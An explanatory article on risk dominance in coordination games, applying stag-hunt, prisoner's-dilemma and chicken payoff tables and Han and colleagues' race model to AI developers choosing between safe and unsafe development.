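# Risk dominance in two-strategy games and the choice between safe and unsafe AI development

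## Two-strategy games with more than one stable outcome

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Many of these situations have more than one stable outcome, meaning an outcome where no player has a reason to change strategy alone. Risk dominance is a criterion for predicting which stable outcome the players will reach. Roughly, it picks the one that is the better bet for a player unsure what the other will do. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced it in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988).

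Researchers now apply risk dominance to companies that compete to build artificial intelligence and can either follow safety precautions or skip them to save money and time. If careful and careless development are each stable once every company has adopted them, risk dominance predicts which one the companies will settle on and how strong enforcement must be to change that. The prediction depends entirely on the payoffs, so the payoff table comes first.

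### The payoff table

Two developers, A and B, are building the same kind of AI system. Each chooses Safe (follow the precautions) or Unsafe (skip them). They choose at the same time, and neither can hold the other to a promise. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | R, R | S, T |
| **A: Unsafe** | T, S | P, P |

A payoff is a number for how much a developer values an outcome overall, including revenue, the cost of precautions and its own losses in an accident. Harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that the developer pays for it or cares about it. The game is symmetric, meaning that the two developers could swap places without changing the payoffs, so four numbers are enough to describe it.

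The letters R, P, T and S come from older work on cooperation, where the strategies are "cooperate" and "defect". R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation to defect against a cooperator, and S the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*). Here Safe corresponds to cooperating and Unsafe to defecting.

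The analysis depends mostly on two differences between these numbers. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on learning systems that face such conflicts, calls T − R *greed* and P − S *fear*. Greed is what a developer gains by switching to Unsafe when its rival is Safe, and fear is what it loses by staying Safe when its rival is Unsafe. Either can be negative, and neither term describes a company's state of mind.

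One strategy *dominates* another if it pays a player more whatever the other player does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The mathematician John Nash defined both terms in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) for players who act independently, and pointed out that a dominated strategy can never be part of an equilibrium. He also proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise between their strategies, but a game can have more than one.

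To find the equilibria of a particular table, go through the cells and ask whether either developer would do better by switching while the other stays put. At Safe/Safe the gain from switching is greed, so Safe/Safe is an equilibrium when greed is negative. At Unsafe/Unsafe the loss from switching is fear, so that cell is an equilibrium when fear is positive. (If either difference is exactly zero the developer is indifferent, and the game sits on a border between two kinds.)

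### Four kinds of symmetric game

Greed and fear can each be positive or negative, which gives four kinds of game.

| | Fear negative (S > P) | Fear positive (P > S) |
|---|---|---|
| **Greed negative (R > T)** | Safe dominant | Coordination game |
| **Greed positive (T > R)** | Chicken | Unsafe dominant |

In the numerical examples below, greed and fear are always 1 or −1, so only their signs differ. Leibo and colleagues and Baumann both use the tables shown here for the last three kinds of game. The stories about developers illustrate what the numbers could mean, but which game real developers face is disputed.

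**Safe dominant.** Suppose that customers avoid untested systems, so that precautions pay for themselves whatever the rival does.

| | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Safe earns 4 against a Safe rival, where Unsafe would earn 3, and 2 against an Unsafe rival, where Unsafe would earn 1, so Safe/Safe is the only equilibrium. Game theorists call this game harmony, and *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) includes it only for completeness, since it poses no dilemma. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls it Prisoner's Delight in *Evolution and the Social Contract*. In his example, two men are in a rowboat, each with a full set of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. Each would row even if the other didn't, and if the other is rowing, he still prefers to row so that they get home faster.

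**Unsafe dominant.** Now suppose that skipping precautions always buys a lead, or prevents the rival from getting one.

| | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Unsafe gives a developer 1 more than Safe in either column, so Unsafe/Unsafe is the only equilibrium. Both developers get 1 when they could have had 3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists. The dilemma requires R to be greater than P, as well as a dominant Unsafe strategy. If P rises from 1 to 3.5 in the table, Unsafe still dominates, but both developers now prefer Unsafe/Unsafe to Safe/Safe.

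**Chicken.** Here two careless developers together bring on a disaster that is costly to both, while one careless developer gets away with it.

| | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each developer's best reply is to do the opposite of its rival. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, each with one Safe developer and one Unsafe one, and the developers have to settle which of them gives way. Neither Safe/Safe nor Unsafe/Unsafe is an equilibrium, so there is no question of which of those two will last. *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (2016) lists "snowdrift" and "hawks and doves" as other names for the same game.

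The last kind, the **coordination game**, has negative greed and positive fear. A developer gains from taking precautions if its rival takes them too, but loses by taking them alone.

| | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A developer that switches strategy alone lowers its payoff from 4 to 3 at Safe/Safe and from 1 to 0 at Unsafe/Unsafe, so both outcomes are equilibria. Since Safe/Safe also pays both developers more, this coordination game is a *stag hunt*. Not every coordination game is a stag hunt. If P were 5 instead of 1, there would still be two equilibria, but both developers would be better off at Unsafe/Unsafe.

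(A third equilibrium exists, in which each developer randomises in exactly the proportion that leaves the other indifferent. It is fragile. If either leans slightly further towards one strategy, the other has a reason to follow, and the pair slides to Safe/Safe or to Unsafe/Unsafe. That leaves two stable outcomes.)

A modest change in one payoff can change the type of game. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) holds R at 3, P at 1 and S at 0, and varies T between 1 and 5. The game is a stag hunt when T is below 3. Above 3, greed becomes positive and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. For the developers, T is the reward for being the only one to cut corners, and estimates of it could easily differ by enough to change which game applies.

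### The stag hunt, and what Nash equilibrium leaves open

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of hunters can catch a deer only if each keeps to his post, and a hare runs past one of them. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, turns this into a two-player game. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other does too and nothing otherwise. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men who can move their boat only if both row.

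In a prisoner's dilemma, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the other player does, so the payoffs alone are enough to predict the outcome. In a stag hunt, a player's best choice depends on what they believe the other will do, and that belief should depend on what the other believes. If both players expect the same choice, whether stag or hare, both make it and the expectation proves correct.

In 1951, Nash called a game solvable only if players could each take a strategy from any of its equilibria, not necessarily the same one, and still be in equilibrium. A prisoner's dilemma among his examples is solvable because it has only one equilibrium. A stag hunt is not, because Safe belongs to one equilibrium and Unsafe to the other, and a Safe developer facing an Unsafe one is in neither. Nash marked his own examples with two such equilibria "Unsolvable". He remarked beside one of them that empirical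 tests showed a tendency towards a particular equilibrium, but did not discuss this further.

Later theorists added requirements to Nash's definition, mostly to eliminate equilibria that would collapse after a small mistake or a small change in the game. These refinements do not help choose between the two equilibria of a stag hunt. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) explain in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that both equilibria are strict, which means that a player who deviates alone is worse off, and that strict equilibria survive every established refinement.

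The prisoner's dilemma can also have more than one stable outcome when players meet repeatedly. Skyrms takes one with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, and supposes that after each round there is a 0.6 chance of another. Players can either always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Over the whole series, two conditional cooperators expect 7.5 each, and a defector who meets one expects 7. Two defectors expect 5 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets a defector expects 4. When both players follow the same plan, neither gains by switching alone, so repetition has turned the dilemma into a stag hunt, where cooperation is possible but not assured.

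An obvious way to choose is to take the *payoff-dominant equilibrium*, the one that gives every player a higher payoff than the other does. In any stag hunt, this is Safe/Safe. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) note in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* that Harsanyi and Selten themselves gave payoff dominance absolute priority over risk dominance in games of this size. The usual argument is that the players would agree on the better equilibrium if they could talk, that both know this, and that they can therefore choose it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group. That assumption leaves unexplained why one player, deciding alone, would run the risk.

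The risk shows up clearly when Skyrms's numbers stand for a developer's payoffs, with stag as Safe and hare as Unsafe.

| This developer's choice | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe | Worst case | Average if the rival is equally likely to do either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Unsafe** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A pessimist who looks only at the worst case goes Unsafe. So does a developer with no idea what its rival will do, who treats the two possibilities as equally likely and compares 2 with 3. Safe becomes the better choice only for a developer more than three-quarters sure that its rival will be Safe too. Such a developer need not be greedy, short-sighted or mistaken about which outcome is better. It just doesn't trust its rival enough. (The vocabulary can trip up a reader here. Game theorists often call hunting hare the "safe" strategy, because its payoff is certain.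 In the developers' game that strategy is Unsafe.)

Van Damme and Carlsson make the same point with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person, with whom you cannot communicate, accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium, and it is better for both than declining. Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would still hesitate, even if the two could talk beforehand.

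Laboratory behaviour supports at least some of this caution. Clark and colleagues had students play a stag hunt for points worth money, against a new opponent in each of ten rounds. Players could choose a certain 800 points or an option that paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. Without communication, pairs reached the 1,000-point equilibrium 2% of the time.

Talking before they choose sometimes helps players cooperate. The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that it works when each player wants the other to cooperate regardless of their own plans, because a player who intends to defect then has good reason to promise cooperation. Clark and colleagues tested this by changing the payoffs so that defecting, the cautious choice, earned 900 against a cooperator and 700 against another defector. In 130 cases both players announced that they would cooperate, and in 32 of those both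 did. Aumann's condition may well hold for AI developers, since one that plans to skip precautions would plausibly still want its rival to be slowed down by them.

In a stag hunt between two developers, Safe/Safe gives both a higher payoff than Unsafe/Unsafe, but a developer with ordinary doubts about its rival may still have good reason to choose Unsafe. This leaves open which of the two outcomes an observer should expect.

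## Calculating which equilibrium is risk-dominant

Risk dominance ranks two equilibria by how much the players would lose by deviating alone from each one. The more a player would lose by leaving an equilibrium, the more they must doubt that the other player will stay before leaving is worthwhile. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book turned this idea into a calculation that needs only the payoff table. Van Damme sets it out in *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) for two players with two strategies each. For the developers, the calculation has four steps.

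1. Check that Safe/Safe and Unsafe/Unsafe are both strict equilibria, so that a developer who switches alone from either one ends up worse off. If either fails, stop.
2. At each equilibrium, find each developer's *deviation loss*: its payoff there minus what it would get by switching while the other stays put.
3. Multiply the two developers' losses at Safe/Safe, and do the same at Unsafe/Unsafe.
4. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. If the products are equal, neither is.

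### Symmetric games

In a symmetric game both developers have the same losses, R − T at Safe/Safe and P − S at Unsafe/Unsafe. (P − S is fear, and R − T is greed with its sign reversed.) Safe/Safe is therefore risk-dominant when

(R − T)² > (P − S)²

Step 1 guarantees that both differences are positive, so taking square roots leaves R − T > P − S. Adding T + S to both sides gives the *sum rule*:

R + S > T + P

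Safe earns (R + S)/2 on average against a rival who is equally likely to play either strategy, and Unsafe earns (T + P)/2. The risk-dominant equilibrium in a symmetric coordination game is therefore the one whose strategy earns more against such a rival.

Van Damme works through a stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2.

| | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

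If only one developer switches away from Safe/Safe, its payoff falls from 4 to 3, a loss of 1. Switching alone from Unsafe/Unsafe lowers its payoff from 2 to 0, a loss of 2. Multiplying the two developers' losses gives 1 × 1 = 1 for Safe/Safe and 2 × 2 = 4 for Unsafe/Unsafe, so Unsafe/Unsafe is risk-dominant, although both developers' payoffs are twice as high at Safe/Safe. The sum rule gives the same result, since Safe's payoffs add up to 4 + 0 = 4 and Unsafe's to 3 + 2 = 5.

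The result depends heavily on P. The table below keeps the other three payoffs fixed. Safe/Safe is payoff-dominant in every row.

| P | Loss at Safe/Safe | Loss at Unsafe/Unsafe | Belief at which a developer is indifferent | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | Safe/Safe |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Neither |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | Unsafe/Unsafe |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3/4 | Unsafe/Unsafe |

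### How sure a developer has to be

The fourth column of the table comes from a short calculation. Let q be the probability a developer assigns to its rival being Safe. Safe then earns qR + (1 − q)S on average, and Unsafe earns qT + (1 − q)P. The two are equal when q(R − T) = (1 − q)(P − S), which gives the *indifference belief*:

q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

A developer does better with Safe if it thinks its rival will choose Safe with probability above q*, and better with Unsafe if it thinks the probability is lower. This threshold is below one half exactly when P − S is smaller than R − T, which is the condition for Safe/Safe to be risk-dominant. In van Damme's example q* is 2/3, so a developer who thinks its rival is 60% likely to choose Safe still does better with Unsafe. In the stag hunt that Clark, Kay and Sefton gave their students, q* is 800/(200 + 800), or 80%. Cooperating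 was the better choice only for a player more than 80% confident that a stranger would cooperate, and without communication few pairs did.

Assuming that the rival flips a coin makes the calculation easy, but it poorly describes what a rational player believes. Gold and Colman (2018) argue in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that if even odds were the right belief, both players would hold it and draw the same conclusion from it. Each could then predict the other's choice with certainty, which contradicts the even odds.

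In Harsanyi and Selten's less direct method, as van Damme describes it, each developer supposes that its rival already has some belief about how likely the Safe equilibrium is. The developer doesn't know that belief, so it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In the example, the rival goes Safe only if its belief is above 2/3, and the chance of that is 1/3. The developer would go Safe only if that chance were above 2/3, so it plans to go Unsafe, and its rival plans the same for the same reason. In general, the estimated chance that the rival goes Safe is 1 − q*, which is greater than q* only if q* is below one half.

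These estimates are provisional. Harsanyi and Selten add a *tracing procedure*, which adjusts plans and expectations together until they are consistent. In this example the two plans already form an equilibrium, so the procedure leaves them unchanged.

The indifference belief, q*, is also the threshold that determines which strategy spreads in a population. Suppose many developers meet in pairs and gradually shift towards whichever strategy earns more. If the share of Safe developers is above q*, Safe earns more and spreads until everyone uses it, while below q* the same happens with Unsafe. The starting shares that lead to an outcome are its *basin of attraction*. With q* at 2/3, the basin of Safe/Safe covers a third of the possible starting shares and the basin of Unsafe/Unsafe covers the rest, so the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability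 in symmetric multi-player games* discusses this link for replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies that earn more than the average become more common.

An equilibrium with a larger basin is not necessarily more likely, because the outcome depends on where the industry starts. In this model, an industry that starts out 90% Safe ends up entirely Safe, even though Unsafe/Unsafe has the larger basin. Expecting the risk-dominant outcome from any starting point requires a further assumption, for example that developers are slightly unsure of the payoffs, or that they copy one another and occasionally make mistakes.

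### Half-dominance and larger games

Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, introduced a related idea, *p-dominance*, which measures how much trust an equilibrium requires. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's strategy is a best reply whenever that player thinks the others will play their part with probability at least p. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, point out that an equilibrium in dominant strategies is 0-dominant, because it requires no trust, and that any equilibrium in which no player randomises is 1-dominant.

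An equilibrium that is p-dominant at p = 1/2 is *half-dominant*. In van Damme's example, Safe/Safe is p-dominant only when p is at least 2/3, while Unsafe/Unsafe is p-dominant when p is at least 1/3, so Unsafe/Unsafe is half-dominant. In symmetric coordination games with two players and two strategies, half-dominance is equivalent to risk dominance except in exact ties, where both equilibria are half-dominant and neither is risk-dominant. The advantage of p-dominance is that it also applies to games with more strategies or players.

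With more than two players, different versions of risk dominance can select different equilibria. Van Damme considers a stag hunt for n players in which Safe yields 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise, while Unsafe always yields x, a number between 0 and 1. Harsanyi and Selten's method selects Safe when (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ > x. Carlsson and van Damme, who start from slight uncertainty about the payoffs, find that players should choose Safe when x < 1/n. With two players, both conditions reduce to x < 1/2. With three, the cut-offs are about 0.38 and 0.33, so at x = 0.35 Harsanyi and Selten's method selects Safe and Carlsson and van Damme's selects Unsafe. Anyone who calls an outcome risk-dominant in a race between three or more developers therefore has to say which version they mean.

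### When the developers have different payoffs

The sum rule assumes a symmetric game, so an asymmetric one requires the full product test. In Skyrms's stag hunt, Safe yields 4 if both players choose it and 0 otherwise, while Unsafe always yields 3. If A is an established company that gains much more than B from a careful industry, its payoff at Safe/Safe could be 9 instead of 4.

| | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
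|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 9, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both equilibria are still strict. The losses are:

| | A's loss | B's loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe/Safe** | 9 − 3 = 6 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 6 |
| **Unsafe/Unsafe** | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 9 |

Unsafe/Unsafe is risk-dominant, but two simpler tests fail to show this. If each player assumes the other is equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe, A prefers Safe (an expected payoff of 4.5 against 3) and B prefers Unsafe (3 against 2), so the first test doesn't select an equilibrium. The second test adds the losses from deviating instead of multiplying them. It gives 7 for Safe/Safe and 6 for Unsafe/Unsafe, which wrongly selects Safe/Safe.

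B's reluctance to go Safe outweighs A's enthusiasm. A is willing to go Safe if it thinks B is more than 1/3 likely to do so, but B has to think A is more than 3/4 likely to. Van Damme shows that the product test is equivalent to adding these two indifference beliefs. Safe/Safe is risk-dominant if the sum is less than 1, and Unsafe/Unsafe is risk-dominant if it is more than 1. Here the sum is 13/12, so Unsafe/Unsafe is risk-dominant. Neither equilibrium is half-dominant, because each requires one player to be more than 1/2 sure of the other. B must be 3/4 sure that A will be Safe for Safe/Safe, and A must be 2/3 sure that B will be Unsafe for Unsafe/Unsafe.

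The test multiplies the two developers' losses, so it responds most to changes in the smaller one. Adding 0.5 to B's payoff at Safe/Safe would raise B's loss there to 1.5 and make the two products equal at 9. A's payoff would have to rise by 3 to do the same. If both payoffs are in the same currency and both developers care only about average returns, equalizing the products by subsidizing B takes one-sixth as much money as subsidizing A.

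### Why multiply?

Multiplying the losses has the advantage that the result doesn't depend on the units. Dividing all of A's payoffs by ten shrinks A's loss, and therefore the product, by the same factor at both equilibria. But the sums change from 7 against 6 to 1.6 against 3.3, which reverses the answer even though the game is the same.

Harsanyi and Selten also derived the test from four axioms. In plain words, and with a check of each, they are:

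- *Asymmetry and completeness.* Exactly one of three things is true: Safe/Safe risk-dominates, Unsafe/Unsafe does, or neither does. Comparing two products always gives one of these answers.
- *Symmetry.* If the players are in mirror-image positions and each prefers a different equilibrium, neither equilibrium wins. Suppose that A gets 2 and B gets 1 at Safe/Safe, that these payoffs are reversed at Unsafe/Unsafe, and that both get nothing if they choose differently. Both products are 2.
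- *Best-reply invariance.* If players have the same best replies to the same beliefs in two games, the answer is the same in both. In van Damme's example, add 3 to what a developer gets against an Unsafe rival, whichever strategy it uses. S becomes 3 and P becomes 5, but the losses are still 1 and 2.
- *Payoff monotonicity.* If an equilibrium wins or ties, making it more attractive to one player, with everything else unchanged, makes it win. With R = 5 the same example is a tie, at 4 against 4. Raising A's payoff at Safe/Safe to 5.1 gives 4.2 against 4.

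By best-reply invariance, risk dominance depends only on the two developers' indifference beliefs. If these add up to 1, the game has the same best replies as one with mirror-image preferences, so by symmetry neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. Raising a developer's payoff at Safe/Safe lowers how confident that developer must be that the other will choose Safe. By monotonicity, Safe/Safe is therefore risk-dominant whenever the two beliefs add up to less than 1, which is equivalent to the product test.

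Best-reply invariance is the axiom most open to question. In the check above, Safe/Safe paid more before the change (4 against 2) and Unsafe/Unsafe paid more after it (5 against 4), yet the same equilibrium is risk-dominant in both. The test takes no account of harm that a rival's choice does to a developer whatever that developer does itself. Suppose that an Unsafe developer might cause an accident that harms only its rival, and that costs the rival the same amount whether the rival is Safe or Unsafe. S and P fall together, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the result. The accident makes Unsafe/Unsafe a worse outcome without making it any less risk-dominant. (If the accident also hurt the developer that caused it, T would fall too, and the result could change.)

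Changing the units of the payoffs doesn't affect which equilibrium is risk-dominant, but replacing money with how much a developer values it can. *Playing It Safe* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example that, in the developers' terms, has R = 16, S = 0, T = 7 and P = 8, all in money. Against a rival who chooses by coin flip, Safe earns 8 on average and Unsafe earns 7.5, so Safe/Safe is risk-dominant for players who care only about the average. If players are risk-averse and value each sum at its square root, Safe averages 2 and Unsafe about 2.74, so Unsafe/Unsafe is risk-dominant.

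In most stag hunts, this kind of reversal can happen in only one direction. Pease and Whitmeyer call an action *safer* than another if more risk aversion always widens the range of beliefs at which a player prefers it. By their criterion, the action called Unsafe here is the safer one in a stag hunt where T is at least as large as S. In such a game, greater risk aversion can overturn a calculation in money that makes Safe/Safe risk-dominant, but not one that makes Unsafe/Unsafe risk-dominant. A Safe/Safe result should therefore come with a check on how the developers feel about risk.

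### Why payoff dominance came first, and how Harsanyi changed his mind

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory applies risk dominance only when payoff dominance does not decide between the equilibria, so it selects Safe/Safe in van Damme's example.

According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi and Selten reasoned that risk dominance matters only when players are uncertain what the others will do. If one equilibrium is best for everyone, they argued, it is obvious what everyone should do, and the uncertainty disappears. But that conclusion does not follow from the usual assumption that each player maximises their own payoff. Harsanyi and Selten had to add it as a separate principle, which they accepted was an unsatisfactory stopgap. In a postscript to their book, they discussed Aumann's argument that talking cannot create trust in such a game, and concluded that anyone who considers payoff dominance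 part of rationality has to assume it from the start.

Harsanyi later dropped the principle, a change Gold and Colman attribute to Aumann's argument. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he instead proposed measuring how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. These measures give every equilibrium a theoretical probability, and the solution is the equilibrium with the highest probability. According to van Damme, the new theory selects the least risky equilibrium by comparing all of them at once, regardless of which has higher payoffs. This avoids a defect of the older method, which compares equilibria in pairs. In games with more than two strategies or players, pairwise risk dominance can form a cycle.

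The 1988 book is therefore a good source for the definition of risk dominance, but it doesn't support the prediction that developers in a stag hunt will end up at Unsafe/Unsafe when that equilibrium is risk-dominant, because its theory predicts Safe/Safe in that case.

Even when the two criteria agree, people do not reliably follow them. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment in which only half of the subjects chose the strategy for an equilibrium that was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

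### Using the sum rule where it does not apply

Step 1 is easy to skip because the sum rule gives an answer for any four payoffs, but that answer means something different when Safe/Safe and Unsafe/Unsafe are not both equilibria.

In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, R + S is 3 and T + P is 5, so the sum rule favours Unsafe. The rule always predicts correctly when Unsafe dominates, because T is then greater than R and P is greater than S. But calling Unsafe "risk-dominant" here wrongly suggests that a developer would switch to Safe if it became confident enough that its rival would play Safe, as it would in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, only a change in the payoffs will help.

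Calculating the indifference belief reveals this case. The formula divides by zero for these payoffs, and for other games with a dominant strategy it gives a number below 0 or above 1, which cannot be a probability. Kajii and Morris treat games with a single pure-strategy equilibrium separately and use risk dominance only for games with two.

Chicken is easier to get wrong, because the formula gives a plausible number even though neither Safe/Safe nor Unsafe/Unsafe is an equilibrium. Let R = 3, S = 1, T = 3.5 and P = 0. The sum rule favours Safe, by 4 to 3.5. If someone applies the product test without noticing that both "losses" are negative, it gives 0.25 for Safe/Safe and 1 for Unsafe/Unsafe, and so favours Unsafe.

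The indifference belief in this game is 2/3, but here a developer prefers Safe when it thinks its rival is *less* than 2/3 likely to be Safe. In a population that gradually shifts towards whichever strategy earns more, the share of Safe developers settles at 2/3, and the remaining third keep skipping precautions. In chicken, the sum rule favouring Safe therefore means only that most developers end up Safe.

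At each of the game's two pure-strategy equilibria, the Safe developer would lose 1 by switching and the Unsafe one would lose 0.5. The products of these losses are therefore equal, and neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) applies the criterion to chicken and arrives at the equilibrium in which both players randomise, which doesn't single out either strategy.

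Research on AI races often uses "risk-dominant" more broadly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whoever is doing better. It calls one strategy risk-dominant against another if a single newcomer using the first is more likely to take over a population using the second than the reverse. For large populations, the paper gives the sum rule as the condition, without requiring the game to have two equilibria. This definition is consistent as a measure of which strategy spreads more easily, but it covers prisoner's dilemmas and chicken as well as stag hunts.

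The signs of R − T and P − S show which case a published result belongs to. If both are positive, "risk-dominant" has Harsanyi and Selten's meaning. If only one is positive, one strategy is dominant and trust doesn't matter. If both are negative, the game is chicken, and the population ends up with a mixture of the two strategies.

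## Building the payoff table for a race between AI developers

Whether Safe/Safe is risk-dominant among AI developers depends on the values of R, S, T and P. Han and colleagues derive these values from a simple model of a race, which several later papers build on. The model shows how the answer depends on two disputed quantities, the time a developer saves by skipping precautions and the probability that it ruins itself by doing so.

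### One race, step by step

Two developers race to build a powerful AI system. The race has six parameters, shown here with the values from the paper's main example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Rounds of work a Safe developer needs to finish | 100 |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| b | Revenue the two developers divide in each round | 4 |
| c | Cost of precautions in each round | 1 |
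| s | Speed of an Unsafe developer, if a Safe one has speed 1 | 1.5 |
| p_r | Probability that an always-Unsafe developer loses everything | varies |

(The model also has a probability that Unsafe work is detected. It is zero here, because detection is a form of enforcement and has its own effects on the payoffs.)

In a single round, the developers divide the revenue b in proportion to their speeds, and a Safe developer pays c. Two Safe developers earn b/2 − c = 1 each, and two Unsafe ones earn b/2 = 2 each. If only one is Unsafe, it earns sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 and the Safe one earns b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6. Unsafe therefore earns more in every round, whatever the rival does. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play a version of the race, makes the same point about its own payoffs. Only the risk that builds up over the whole race can make Safe worthwhile.

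The first developer to finish wins the whole prize, B, and developers who tie split it. A Safe developer needs W = 100 rounds, and an Unsafe one needs W/s, or about 67. Payoffs are averages per round, so the same prize is worth more to a developer who finishes sooner. Two Safe developers get B/2 each over W rounds, which is 50 per round. An Unsafe developer with a Safe rival gets all of B over W/s rounds, which is 150 per round. Two Unsafe developers tie and get 75 per round each.

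Last, an always-Unsafe developer has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, so its payoffs are multiplied by 1 − p_r. A developer that is Unsafe only some of the time faces a proportionally smaller risk. The table gives the payoff of the developer choosing the row. The paper labels the two strategies AS (always Safe) and AU (always Unsafe).

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
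|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | R = B/(2W) + b/2 − c | S = b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Always Unsafe** | T = (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | P = (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + b/2) |

With the example values, R is 51, S is 0.6, T is 152.4 × (1 − p_r) and P is 77 × (1 − p_r). If p_r is 0.7, T is 45.7 and P is 23.1. A developer that switches strategy alone loses 5.3 at Safe/Safe and 22.5 at Unsafe/Unsafe. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and Unsafe/Unsafe is risk-dominant by a wide margin, even though Safe/Safe gives each developer more than twice the payoff.

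### Three thresholds for a large prize

In the example, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the revenue of 4 and the safety cost of 1. When B/W is this much larger than b, we can drop the revenue and the safety cost from the table. Dividing the remaining payoffs by B/W leaves only two unknowns.

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | R = 1/2 | S = 0 |
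| **Always Unsafe** | T = (1 − p_r)s | P = (1 − p_r)s/2 |

Three comparisons between these payoffs give three thresholds for p_r.

- Safe/Safe pays both developers more than Unsafe/Unsafe when R > P. That means 1/2 > (1 − p_r)s/2, or **p_r > 1 − 1/s**.
- Safe/Safe is an equilibrium when R > T. That means 1/2 > (1 − p_r)s, or **p_r > 1 − 1/(2s)**.
- The sum rule favours Safe when R + S > T + P. That means 1/2 > 3(1 − p_r)s/2, or **p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)**.

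Han and colleagues give the first and third conditions. The second follows from the same table and is needed to tell which game the developers are playing.

| Speed s | Safe/Safe pays more above | Safe/Safe is an equilibrium above | Safe/Safe is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Dropping the small terms does little harm in the example. Keeping them gives thresholds of 0.34, 0.67 and 0.78 at s = 1.5.

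No matter how small the speed advantage, Safe/Safe is an equilibrium only if cutting corners carries more than a one-in-two chance of losing everything, and it is risk-dominant only if that chance is above two in three. These thresholds are high because the winner takes the whole prize. A developer that is even slightly faster than its rival gets all of B instead of half, so it gains by switching from Safe to Unsafe unless the risk of ruin cuts its expected winnings by at least half.

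### The compliance, dilemma and innovation zones

Han and colleagues use the first and third thresholds to divide the possible races into three zones, and attach a policy to each.

The *compliance zone* lies above 1 − 1/(3s). Developers there get a higher average payoff if all of them are Safe, and the model predicts that they will be, so regulation is unnecessary. The *innovation zone* lies below 1 − 1/s. The model predicts that developers there will be Unsafe, and forcing them to be Safe would lower their average payoff. In the *dilemma zone*, between the two, developers would get a higher average payoff if all of them were Safe, but the model predicts that they will be Unsafe. The paper recommends regulating unsafe behaviour only in this zone.

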